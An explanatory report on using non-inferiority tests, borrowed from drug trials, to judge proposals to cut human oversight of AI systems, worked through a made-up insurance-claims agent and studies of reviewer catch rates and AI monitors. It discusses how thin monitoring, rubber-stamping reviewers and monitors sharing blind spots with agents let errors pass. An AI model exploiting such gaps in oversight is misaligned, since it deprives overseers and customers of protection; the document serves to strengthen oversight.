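# Non-Inferiority Testing for Decisions to Reduce Oversight of Deployed AI Systems

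## What does it mean to show that less oversight is no worse?

A non-inferiority test is a statistical test of whether a new arrangement is worse than the present one by less than a stated amount, called the margin. The method is standard in drug trials. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), researchers usually use it because they cannot ethically give some patients a placebo when an effective treatment already prevents death or irreversible injury. Instead, they compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that patients would lose little by switching.

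Organisations that use AI systems face a similar decision. They oversee those systems with human review, automated monitoring, approval steps and other checks that can catch or stop a harmful action. This oversight takes time and money, and eventually someone proposes reducing it. The proposal depends on the claim that harm will not rise, or will not rise by much. A non-inferiority test makes that claim testable by specifying the largest acceptable increase in harm.

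### Companies are already cutting review

In software development, the review each change receives can fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. If the hours of human review had stayed the same, each change would have received about a twelfth as much review time in September as in May.

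The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, decided to aim for "the minimum amount of human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents" (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). A revert undoes a change after it has gone in. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes layers of automated verification and AI review, with human approval that depends on risk. As worded, the team's target is a non-inferiority claim without a number, because it doesn't specify how large a rise in incidents would count as a rise.

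Other companies are also handing code review to AI. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations have clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the 47% may be too high.

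In safety monitoring the human share is far smaller. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calculates from company disclosures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding trajectories reach a dedicated human safety reviewer. A trajectory is the record of an AI agent's steps on a task. The trade site IT Brief UK reports about 1,000 conversations escalated over five months, out of tens of millions of trajectories, which fits this range. Many of the 1,000 came from staff deliberately provoking the system, so the share of ordinary work that reached a person was lower still.

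At Anthropic, the share of transcripts that people read depends heavily on the denominator. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or 0.05%. But the monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts, according to Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Pistillo and colleagues cite. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. The estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

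All of these are shares of activity, and a small share does not necessarily mean more harm. Reviewing fifty transcripts a week may be enough if the filters select the right ones. Tests are needed to establish whether the filters do so and whether reviewers notice what is wrong. Companies have begun to let outsiders test their automated monitors by planting failures in agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable test, run or published, of the people who review the work after those monitors.

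### An example: reviewing insurance claims

Suppose an AI agent decides 100,000 insurance claims a month. Without human review, 1.0% of claims (1,000 a month) end in a harmful error, such as a wrongful refusal to pay for an operation. When a person reviews every claim, the harm rate falls to 0.4% (400 a month). The oversight effect is the difference between these rates, 0.6 percentage points, which means that review prevents 600 harmful errors a month.

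The insurer now proposes that people review only the 20% of claims that an automated monitor ranks as riskiest. No one would read the other 80,000 a month. All these numbers are made up, and few real organisations have measured their harm rate both with and without review, as this insurer has.

### How a non-inferiority test reverses the question

Suppose the insurer assigns some claims at random to full review and others to the lighter arrangement, and independent auditors later establish which claims ended in harm. The two groups will differ partly by luck. A confidence interval expresses how much room luck leaves. For two harm rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ claims, the usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is

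(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

If many insurers ran the same study and each calculated its interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Loosely, the interval is the range of values for the true difference that are consistent with the data, and it gets narrower as the study includes more claims.

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that researchers reject only if the data fit it badly enough. In an ordinary trial, the null hypothesis is that the two arrangements do not differ. If the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, the researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference statistically significant. If the interval includes zero, they do not reject the null hypothesis, but this does not show that it is true.

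In a non-inferiority test the null hypothesis is that the new arrangement is unacceptably worse. Write d for the harm rate under reduced oversight minus the harm rate under present oversight, and M for the margin:

- Null hypothesis: d ≥ M (harm rises by the margin or more)
- Alternative: d < M (harm rises by less than the margin, stays level or falls)

The insurer may reject the null hypothesis only if the whole 95% interval for d lies below M. The interval misses the true value of d about 5% of the time, and in about half of those cases the whole interval lies below it. An arrangement that truly raises harm by M therefore has about a 2.5% chance of passing, and one that raises harm by more has a smaller chance.

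The FDA reverses the subtraction because its outcome is a benefit, so the existing drug's effect minus the new drug's effect must be less than M. Its guidance also does not cover the use of such trials to judge a drug's safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) offers a closer model for an oversight cut. It includes comparisons of "non-inferior safety", which aim to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The draft separates these from equivalence comparisons, where the interval must also stay above −M. An oversight cut needs only the one-sided version, because a reduction in errors under lighter review would not be a problem.

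An ordinary test requires whoever believes the cut does damage to produce enough data to show it. A non-inferiority test shifts this burden of proof to the person who wants the cut, so the present oversight stays if the data are thin.

### The possible results on one line

This example uses a placeholder margin of 0.1 percentage points, or 100 additional harmful errors a month. Choosing a defensible margin is a problem in itself. The line below shows the change in the harm rate, in percentage points, with worse results to the right. Each star is a study's estimate and the brackets mark its 95% interval.

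```
                              no change  margin
                      -0.10       0       +0.10     +0.20
                        +---------+---------+---------+
Superior                 (---*---)|         |
Non-inferior                  (----*----)   |
Non-inferior but worse            | (--*--) |
Inconclusive                (----------*----------)
Inferior                          |         | (---*---)
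```

A superior result means that harm fell, so it also passes the non-inferiority test. An inferior result means that harm rose by more than the margin. A result is inconclusive when the interval straddles the margin, because the cut may or may not be acceptable. Such an interval can lie wholly above zero, in which case the insurer knows that the cut does damage but not whether the damage is tolerable.

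The "non-inferior but worse" row surprises people. Its interval runs from +0.02 to +0.08, so the data rule out both a rise as large as the margin and no rise at all. The arrangement passes even though between 20 and 80 more customers a month suffer a harmful error. The FDA includes this case among its possible trial results and warns that "non-inferior" has a special meaning, well short of "as effective as". "No worse" is a poor translation because a pass shows only that the arrangement is worse by less than the margin, if it is worse at all. Whether the saving is worth that much harm is a separate judgement. The EMA draft likewise states that, for drugs, rejecting the null hypothesis does not automatically lead to a favourable decision on benefits and risks.

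### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety

Suppose the insurer runs a small trial with 1,000 claims in each group. Under full review 4 claims end in a harmful error, and under the lighter arrangement 6 do. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, and the formula gives an interval from about −0.42 to +0.82. With so few errors the formula is rough, and better methods give a somewhat wider interval. Because the interval includes zero, an analyst could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference, and a manager could take this to mean the cut is safe.

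But the interval also includes +0.6 points, which is what the insurer would lose by abolishing review altogether. The result is therefore consistent with both a harmless change and the loss of everything that review achieves. Equal error counts would hardly help, because with 4 errors in each group the estimated difference is zero but the interval still reaches about +0.55 points, or 550 additional harmful errors a month. The FDA also illustrates this case, with an estimated difference of zero and non-inferiority "not demonstrated".

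The fallacy also rewards weak studies. If the insurer stopped reviewing claims entirely and ran a trial of this size, the result would be "no significant difference" about six times in ten, even though harm had risen from 0.4% to 1.0%. A smaller trial would produce this result even more often. Anyone who wants a reassuring result therefore has a reason to collect little data under the ordinary test, but a lot under the non-inferiority test.

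In a larger trial, with 100,000 claims in each group, 400 end in harm under full review and 420 under the lighter arrangement. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to +0.08 percentage points. It lies entirely below the margin of 0.1, so the cut passes. Neither trial shows a significant difference, but only the larger one gives a reason to go ahead. A software team that trims human review and sees no rise in incidents for a few weeks also has an estimate near zero, and needs to know how wide the interval around it is. For very rare and very serious harms, the interval may stay too wide whatever the team does.

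### Four kinds of reduction and what to compare

The right comparison depends on how the insurer reduces oversight. Suppose it instead reviews a random 20% of claims. The expected harm rate is then 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 1.0% = 0.88%, or 480 more harmful errors a month than under full review. The trial should compare full review with sampled review and count harm across all claims, including unreviewed ones. If the insurer counted harm only among reviewed claims, it would find 0.4% under both arrangements and miss the increase.

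Reviewing only flagged cases, as the insurer proposes, should catch more errors than reviewing a random sample, provided that the monitor ranks claims better than chance. Suppose that reviewers catch the same proportion of errors wherever they look, and let s be the share of the agent's harmful errors that falls in the monitor's top 20%. The harm rate after the cut is then 1.0% − s × 0.6%. A monitor that ranks claims no better than chance has s = 0.2 and gives 0.88% again, and a perfect one gives 0.4%. To stay within a margin of 0.1 points, the top 20% must contain more than five sixths of the errors. The comparison is again with full review of all claims, but the result depends on how many errors are in the 80% that the monitor doesn't flag. The insurer can gather some evidence about this while people still read every claim, by counting how many of their 600 monthly catches fall outside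 the monitor's top 20%. If the number is near or above 100, a trial is unlikely to show that the proposal stays within the margin.

If an automated monitor replaces the reviewers, the trial should compare the two on the same stream of claims, much as a drug trial compares a new medicine with an old one. Both could miss the same number of errors but differ in the kinds they miss. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, so a monitor might catch many small slips that tired reviewers miss but pass serious mistakes that a person would have stopped. The insurer would therefore need to count serious errors separately.

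Testing whether the check can be removed requires comparing review with no review, as in a placebo trial. This trial measures the effect of oversight itself, so removal should pass only if that effect is smaller than the margin. In the claims example, removal clearly fails because the effect is 0.6 points and the margin is 0.1. A real insurer would probably not know the size of its effect. If its reviewers approve whatever the agent puts in front of them, any lighter arrangement will perform as well as they do and will pass a trial with enough claims.

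## Does the present oversight prevent harm, and could a trial tell?

Reduced oversight can pass a non-inferiority test because the present oversight prevents harm and the reduced version does nearly as well. It can also pass because the present oversight never worked, or because the trial was too crude to detect the added harm. The confidence interval can look the same in all three cases, so the insurer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

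### Why sloppy measurement favours the cut

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. Careless work can reduce it, even when the mistakes are unsystematic. In an ordinary trial, this mostly hurts the people running it, because it hides the improvement they hoped to show. In a non-inferiority trial it helps them, because, as the EMA draft warns, a lack of assay sensitivity makes treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the chance of a false pass.

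Suppose that reviewing fewer claims raises the true harm rate from 0.40% to 0.55%. The increase of 0.15 percentage points exceeds the margin of 0.1, so the cut should fail the test. But if the auditors find only half of the harmful errors in each group, they record rates of 0.200% and 0.275%, an increase of 0.075 points. With 500,000 claims in each group, the interval would run from about 0.056 to 0.094, and the cut would pass. This happens even though the auditors miss the same share of errors in both groups, and a larger trial would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

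Staff can also reduce the difference between the groups. If conscientious reviewers keep reading claims they are supposed to skip under the lighter arrangement, the trial compares full review with nearly full review.

### Does the safeguard still work as well as it did?

A drug trial without a placebo group cannot directly show that the existing drug works, so researchers rely on older trials. They have to assume that the drug still works about as well as it did in those trials, which is called the constancy assumption. Under the EMA draft, they should support this assumption by comparing the new trial with the old ones, including the patients, the responses to the existing drug, the departures from protocol and the missing data. If the existing drug performs differently from before, the margin may no longer be appropriate.

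Constancy is harder to defend for oversight than for most drugs, because developers update the agent, reviewers get used to it, and workloads grow. Suppose the insurer measured the effect of its oversight a year ago, when the agent made harmful errors on 1.0% of claims and reviewers caught 60% of them. Since then the agent's error rate has fallen to 0.5%, and the reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch only 20%. The harm rate under full review is still 0.4%, so the monthly figures have not changed. But review now prevents 100 harmful errors a month instead of 600, which is no more than the margin.

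### If reviewers approve everything

If reviewers approve every decision unread, removing them adds no harm, and a trial that passes their removal is correct. Even with careful auditing, though, that result does not show that the agent is safe, because the agent still makes 1,000 harmful errors a month.

One manager might argue for dropping the review, since it costs money and lets everyone believe that someone is checking. Another might argue for repairing it, since a review that caught 60% of errors would prevent 600 a month. The trial can't settle this because neither group received a working review. The insurer would have to find out what a repaired review catches and what it costs, ideally by including one in the trial.

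The EMA draft advises against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group when assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start. If a placebo is not feasible, it suggests trying to show that the new treatment is better than the existing one. The same advice suits an organisation that suspects its reviewers of rubber-stamping, because a replacement that catches no problems could match those reviewers but could not catch more than they do.

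### How well do people catch AI errors?

Anthropic's coding agent used to ask its users' permission for many commands by default. In August 2026 the company made an automated classifier the default for most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites users' 97% approval rate for permission prompts as one reason. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are safe. The share of dangerous commands stopped is more informative. According to the site Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The human rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so people may scrutinise occasional large decisions and still approve frequent small ones with little thought.

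Anthropic concluded that the classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Manual reviewers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so merely matching them would be a weak result. The classifier beat them by 75 percentage points, which is a strong result, although it still missed 116 dangerous commands.

People also miss errors when they have more time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, and in some tasks planted a defect that passed those checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring which errors they catch.

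People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. This group's diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group given unmodified suggestions, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so accuracy may have fallen further among those who read a wrong suggestion.

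The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Some studies find that people do add protection. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to require cash bail. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation. Seeing it increased the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Replacing the judge with the algorithm would have done measurable harm,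 at least in this interim data, because the algorithm alone would have required cash bail from substantially more people who would not have gone on to commit a new crime.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which oversight by cardiologists also helped. The cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of answers from AMIE, a medical language model. Their oversight revealed most fabrications, and the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count and would leave out any fabrications they missed.

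In other medical trials, the human contribution is hard to detect. *AI Consilium (2026)* summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors working with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. This lack of a significant difference does not show that the doctors added nothing.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks and proxy measures, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* finds across the field. The planted errors were also far more common than errors in ordinary work. The radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, whereas the insurer's reviewers would see a harmful error in one claim in a hundred. People tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare, so real catch rates may be lower than in these studies. An organisation can't infer from the literature either that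 its own oversight prevents harm or that it doesn't.

### Can organisations repair weak review?

The evidence for repair is mixed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 28% of planted defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of the gain. Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more attentive only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between.

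*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight (2026)* tested a new interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers (2026)* reports that scientific peer reviewers in one trial found an average of 2.6 of nine planted major errors, and that short training courses for reviewers brought only modest improvements.

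More checking may be the most reliable fix, though the clearest evidence comes from AI reviewers. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages (2026)*, an AI reviewer that could look up one figure caught a third of the planted errors in a financial brief, and one that could look up nine caught them all. If the insurer's reviewers have thirty seconds per claim, giving them five minutes might help more than redesigning their screens.

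### When oversight keeps the record of harm

Many organisations learn about their AI system's errors from the people who review its work, so if they reduce the review, they learn about fewer of those errors.

Suppose the insurer counts harmful errors from its reviewers' logs. Under full review, reviewers log 600 errors a month, all caught in time, and miss another 400, which reach customers. The insurer then limits review to the riskiest 20% of claims, which contain 70% of the agent's harmful errors. Reviewers now log 420 errors a month, 30% fewer than before, but the number that reach customers rises from 400 to 580. If the insurer abolished review, it would log no errors.

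The bias can be less obvious. A software team that counts reverts relies on someone noticing the fault, and reviewers who know the code may be the most likely to notice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that when people review only a sample of decisions, errors in the rest may go unrecorded. Customer complaints are a more even measure because they don't depend on the insurer's reviewers, but customers who never learn that a refusal was wrong won't complain.

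### What a clean record measures

A good record built up under review belongs to the agent and the reviewers together. Let e be the share of claims that the agent would get harmfully wrong on its own, and c the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Then:

- Harm rate under review = e × (1 − c)
- Oversight effect = e − e × (1 − c) = e × c

The insurer sees a harm rate of 0.4%, which very different combinations of e and c would produce:

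| Agent's own error rate (e) | Share caught (c) | Harm rate under review | Extra harmful errors a month without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 1.0% | 60% | 0.4% | 600 |
| 4.0% | 90% | 0.4% | 3,600 |

Years of records would give a more precise estimate of the 0.4% but wouldn't show which row is true. Short records are even weaker evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) calculates that ten clean approvals in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

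Reviewers' logs give only partial information about e and c. When a reviewer overturns the agent's decision, nobody sees what would have happened if it had stood, so some logged "catches" may be correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturned. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes can be observed. In the Wisconsin study, when the judge demanded bail, nobody could observe how the defendant would have behaved if released without it.

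Ben-Michael and colleagues partly solved the problem by randomising whether the judge saw the algorithm's advice. People who would commit no new crime if released without bail make up the same share of both groups, apart from chance. The judge either releases such a person or needlessly demands bail, and only the correct releases can be identified from the records. But if seeing the advice lowers the share correctly released by two points, it must raise the share needlessly held to bail by two points, so the researchers could estimate the change in errors without knowing the total. No group had its cases decided by the algorithm alone, so they could only calculate upper and lower bounds for that option. An insurer that has always reviewed every claim has a similar problem estimating what the agent would do alone.

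### How to measure the oversight effect

An independent audit can find bad outcomes that would otherwise be missed. Auditors outside the review check outcomes the same way in both groups, without knowing which group a claim belongs to. The ADAMON study of lighter monitoring in clinical trials relied on audits for this reason. Auditors can also be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a comparison in which a human audit and an AI agent agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found that both had made mistakes. Using several AI auditors may add little, because they tend to share errors. In one study, a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes.

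The insurer can measure c with seeded errors. It places known faults among real claims, counts how many the reviewers catch, and withdraws the rest before they affect a customer. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS report describes. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of baggage, and screeners learn afterwards whether they spotted them. For AI developers, Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Testing the two together matters because a reviewer can't catch a flaw that the monitor never passes on.

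If reviewers catch 240 of 400 seeded errors, c is about 60%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 65%. But seeded errors may be easier to catch than the agent's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the problem. Let b(x) be the probability that the agent makes an error on case x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. The average share of cases in which an error escapes is

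E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the same cases are difficult for both the agent and the reviewers. Suppose half of all claims are easy, with an agent error rate of 0.2% and a reviewer miss rate of 10%. The other half are hard, with rates of 1.8% and 70%. On average, the agent errs on 1.0% of claims and reviewers miss 40% of errors seeded evenly across claims. Multiplying these averages gives a harm rate of 0.4%. The true rate is 0.5 × 0.2% × 10% + 0.5 × 1.8% × 70% = 0.64%, because most of the agent's errors are on hard claims, and reviewers catch only 36% of its errors overall. To check for this, the insurer can compare the miss rate on seeded errors with the miss rate on the agent's own errors, as found by the auditors.

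The most direct way to measure whether review prevents harm is to include a group of claims with no review. The EMA draft calls a trial with the new treatment, the existing one and a placebo the best scientific design, but says it is often hard to justify ethically. It may be acceptable when the disease is temporary or progresses slowly, and a limited period on placebo causes no lasting harm. By the same reasoning, the insurer could omit review for small reimbursements that it can correct within days, but not for urgent operations. The result would apply only to the kinds of claims included in the trial.

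Suppose that auditors judge this acceptable for a representative set of claims, and the insurer assigns 53,000 at random to full review and 53,000 to none. Auditors find 212 harmful errors with review (0.4%) and 530 without it (1.0%). The oversight effect is 1.0% − 0.4% = 0.6 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √[ (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.010 × 0.990) / 53,000 ] × 100 = 0.6 ± 0.1

The interval therefore runs from 0.5 to 0.7, if the agent behaves the same whether or not it is watched. But to get an interval this narrow, the unreviewed customers suffer 318 more harmful errors than the reviewed ones, unless auditors find and reverse them in time. With 5,000 claims in each group, the difference would be about 30 errors, and the interval would run from roughly 0.27 to 0.93. Even this smaller trial would show that the review prevents harm and that the auditors can detect the difference.

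If leaving any group without review would be unethical, auditors can instead judge both the agent's proposed decision and the final decision on each reviewed claim. No customer loses protection, but the auditors have to estimate what harm the proposed decision would have caused.

### What a harm rate leaves out

Review can have value that a harm rate does not measure. Ghanem identifies three functions that remain with people however good automated checks become: deciding what the system should do, answering for the results, and stopping it as a last resort. None of these requires a person to approve each action, so the insurer could cut its claim-by-claim review and keep all three. But someone other than the departing reviewers would need the authority and information to perform them.

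Customers also need a way to contest decisions. Two insurers might both have a harm rate of 0.4%, while only one lets customers get an explanation and have a person reverse a refusal. Keeping reviewers does not guarantee fair treatment. The EDPS report describes a study in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

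The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can override its output and halt it, for example with a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which can confirm that the button exists, with experiments that test whether people intervene when they should. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. They warn that a surge of flags could lengthen the delay considerably.

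If a faulty update made the insurer's agent harmfully wrong on 10% of claims, it would cause about 330 harmful errors a day. If the present staff would stop it in two days and a reduced staff in ten, the staff cut would lead to about 2,700 additional harmful errors. A trial in which no such update occurred would not reveal these additional errors.

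## How much extra harm may the margin allow?

The insurer's margin of 0.1 percentage points has so far been a placeholder. Drug regulators require that a margin be smaller than the benefit of the existing treatment and that patients could reasonably accept the loss it allows.

The FDA calls these limits M1 and M2. M1 is the whole benefit that researchers can confidently assume the existing drug has in the new trial. They usually set it at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval from past trials of that drug against placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that benefit, and choosing it is a matter of judgement. M2 can never exceed M1, because a drug that loses all of M1 may be no better than a placebo.

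The FDA's example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In past trials it reduced deaths by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. The agency decided that a new clot-dissolving drug should lose no more than half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial of reteplase ruled out a 1.05-point increase in deaths, and the FDA approved the drug.

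The EMA draft expresses the same idea as the fraction of benefit preserved. If L is the lower limit of the existing treatment's benefit and M is the margin, then

Fraction preserved = (L − M) / L

In the draft's example, the interval for the benefit runs from 10 to 16 and the margin is 4, so a drug that passes preserves at least (10 − 4)/10 = 60% of the benefit. The formula uses 10 rather than the midpoint, 13, in case the past trials overestimated the benefit.

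### M1 and M2 for oversight

For oversight, the equivalent of a placebo is no oversight. In the insurer's trial with and without review, the estimated oversight effect was between 0.5 and 0.7 points, so M1 is 0.5 points, and a margin of 0.1 preserves (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 80% of the benefit. If the insurer preserved half, as is usual in heart-drug trials, the margin would be 0.25 points, or 250 more harmful errors a month.

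Weaker evidence about the present safeguard leaves less room to reduce it. With only 5,000 claims in each group, the lower limit was about 0.27 points, so the same margin of 0.1 points would preserve only 63% of it. An insurer with no evidence that its review works has an M1 of zero and can't justify any margin this way.

Some statisticians think M1 should be enough. *Comments on Draft FDA Guidance for Industry*, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry's response to the agency's 2010 draft, objects that M2 is subjective and that different companies' advisers would choose different values. It also argues that a drug tested against a placebo only has to show some effect, so a drug tested against a rival should not face a higher standard. That is reasonable when the aim is to learn whether a new drug works at all. The insurer, however, already has a safeguard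 that works, and a margin equal to M1 would let it add almost 500 harmful errors a month, so for oversight the limit on extra harm has to come mainly from M2.

### Fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The method described so far is the fixed-margin method, which turns the past evidence into a single number before the trial starts. The synthesis method instead combines the past and new data in one calculation. The two methods differ in how they add up uncertainty. If SE₁ is the standard error of the past estimate and SE₂ that of the new one, the combined standard error is

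- Fixed margin: SE₁ + SE₂
- Synthesis: √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

In the EMA draft's example, the two standard errors are 1.53 and 3.06. Their combined value is 4.59 under the fixed-margin method and 3.42 under synthesis. A trial can therefore pass with less data under synthesis, which is why EFSPI preferred it.

Synthesis has a serious drawback for oversight. The insurer could promise in advance to preserve 80% of whatever review achieves, but it could not say how many additional errors that would allow, so customers and regulators would find the promise hard to judge.

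Both methods also assume that the safeguard still works as well as it did. The fixed-margin method's larger standard error gives some protection if it doesn't, but Fleming (2007) points out in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* that a change in the treatment's effect causes bias, and the size of a standard error is a poor guide to the size of a bias. If the insurer has replaced its agent since it measured M1, it should measure M1 again.

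### Who bears the harm, and who agreed to it?

The insurer's margin allows 100 more harmful errors a month, or 1,200 a year. In a trial with 100,000 claims in each group, the cut in oversight would pass only if the estimated increase were no more than about 0.043 percentage points, or 43 errors a month.

Fleming makes a similar conversion for a drug used when doctors open blocked heart arteries. A margin that preserved half of the existing drug's benefit would allow about 1.25 more heart attacks for every 1.7 major bleeds avoided. Patients can think about the trade when it is stated this way, and the same group of patients faces both risks.

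When oversight is reduced, one group often gets the savings and another suffers the errors. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) found that the new treatment's main advantage went to the patient in 70 of 114 trials and to the health service in 28. The insurer's proposal resembles those 28 trials, because the company saves reviewers' wages and customers receive the wrongful refusals. Customers would share the gain only if they got faster decisions or lower premiums.

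Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, suggest that "acceptable-inferiority trials" would be a more honest name for non-inferiority trials. They think patients should judge whether the inferiority is acceptable, and they cite methods for asking them, including structured surveys of the trade-offs people would make. Researchers don't often ask patients. Of the 62 trials in the review by Totton and colleagues that justified their margin, only 20 drew on patients' judgement. In *How do we know a treatment is good enough?*, a survey of 41 people who design or analyse such trials, about a quarter were "completely unconfident" that their margin reflected patients' views.

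The insurer could ask a sample of policyholders how many additional errors they would accept in return for a decision a week sooner. Their answer would not be enough on its own, because if most of the errors fell on people with rare illnesses, a majority could accept a risk that they themselves would hardly face.

A margin can also be too small. Willems and colleagues advise a trial that tests whether some heart-attack survivors can do without an implanted defibrillator. Most of these patients never need a shock from the device, and implanting it can cause severe complications. A very narrow margin would make it hard to show that patients can do without one, which would suit the manufacturers but expose patients to avoidable harm. EFSPI asked whether the margin should be zero when the outcome is death. A zero margin would require showing that the new arrangement is better than the old one,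 and an insurer with that rule could almost never move reviewers from routine claims to more useful work.

### Absolute or relative?

The insurer can state its margin as an absolute increase of 0.1 percentage points or as a relative increase of 25%. The two are identical at a harm rate of 0.4% but differ at any other rate.

The FDA found this with streptokinase. Deaths among untreated patients were falling, so even if the drug prevented the same share of deaths, it prevented fewer deaths overall. A margin based on the old figure of 2.1 points could have exceeded the drug's entire current benefit. The agency used a relative margin for later drugs of this type.

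Relative margins can become too generous when the harm rate rises. The OVIVA trial compared antibiotic tablets with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The researchers expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on the intravenous drugs and would have tolerated 10% on tablets (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2019, *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*). The overall failure rate was about 12.5%. At that rate, an absolute margin of five percentage points would allow 17.5% on tablets, and a relative margin that allowed double the failure rate would allow 25%. The researchers decided they could tolerate 20%.

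Quartagno and colleagues propose choosing a margin in advance for every possible base rate. They call the resulting curve a non-inferiority frontier. Their preferred curve keeps arcsin√p₁ − arcsin√p₀ constant, where p₀ is the harm rate under the current arrangement and p₁ is the highest rate allowed under the new one. It falls between the absolute and relative margins. The table applies all three margins to the insurer, assuming that reviewers always catch 60% of the agent's errors. The last four columns show harmful errors per month.

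| Agent's error rate | Harm rate under full review | Prevented by review | Allowed by absolute margin (0.1 points) | Allowed by relative margin (25%) | Allowed by arcsine curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 60 | 100 | 10 | 36 |
| 1.0% | 0.4% | 600 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5.0% | 2.0% | 3,000 | 100 | 500 | 215 |

In the top row, the absolute margin allows more additional errors than review prevents, so the insurer could abolish review and still pass the test. In the bottom row, the relative margin allows 500 more errors a month just when the agent has become much worse. The insurer could avoid these problems by requiring any cut in review to meet both margins.

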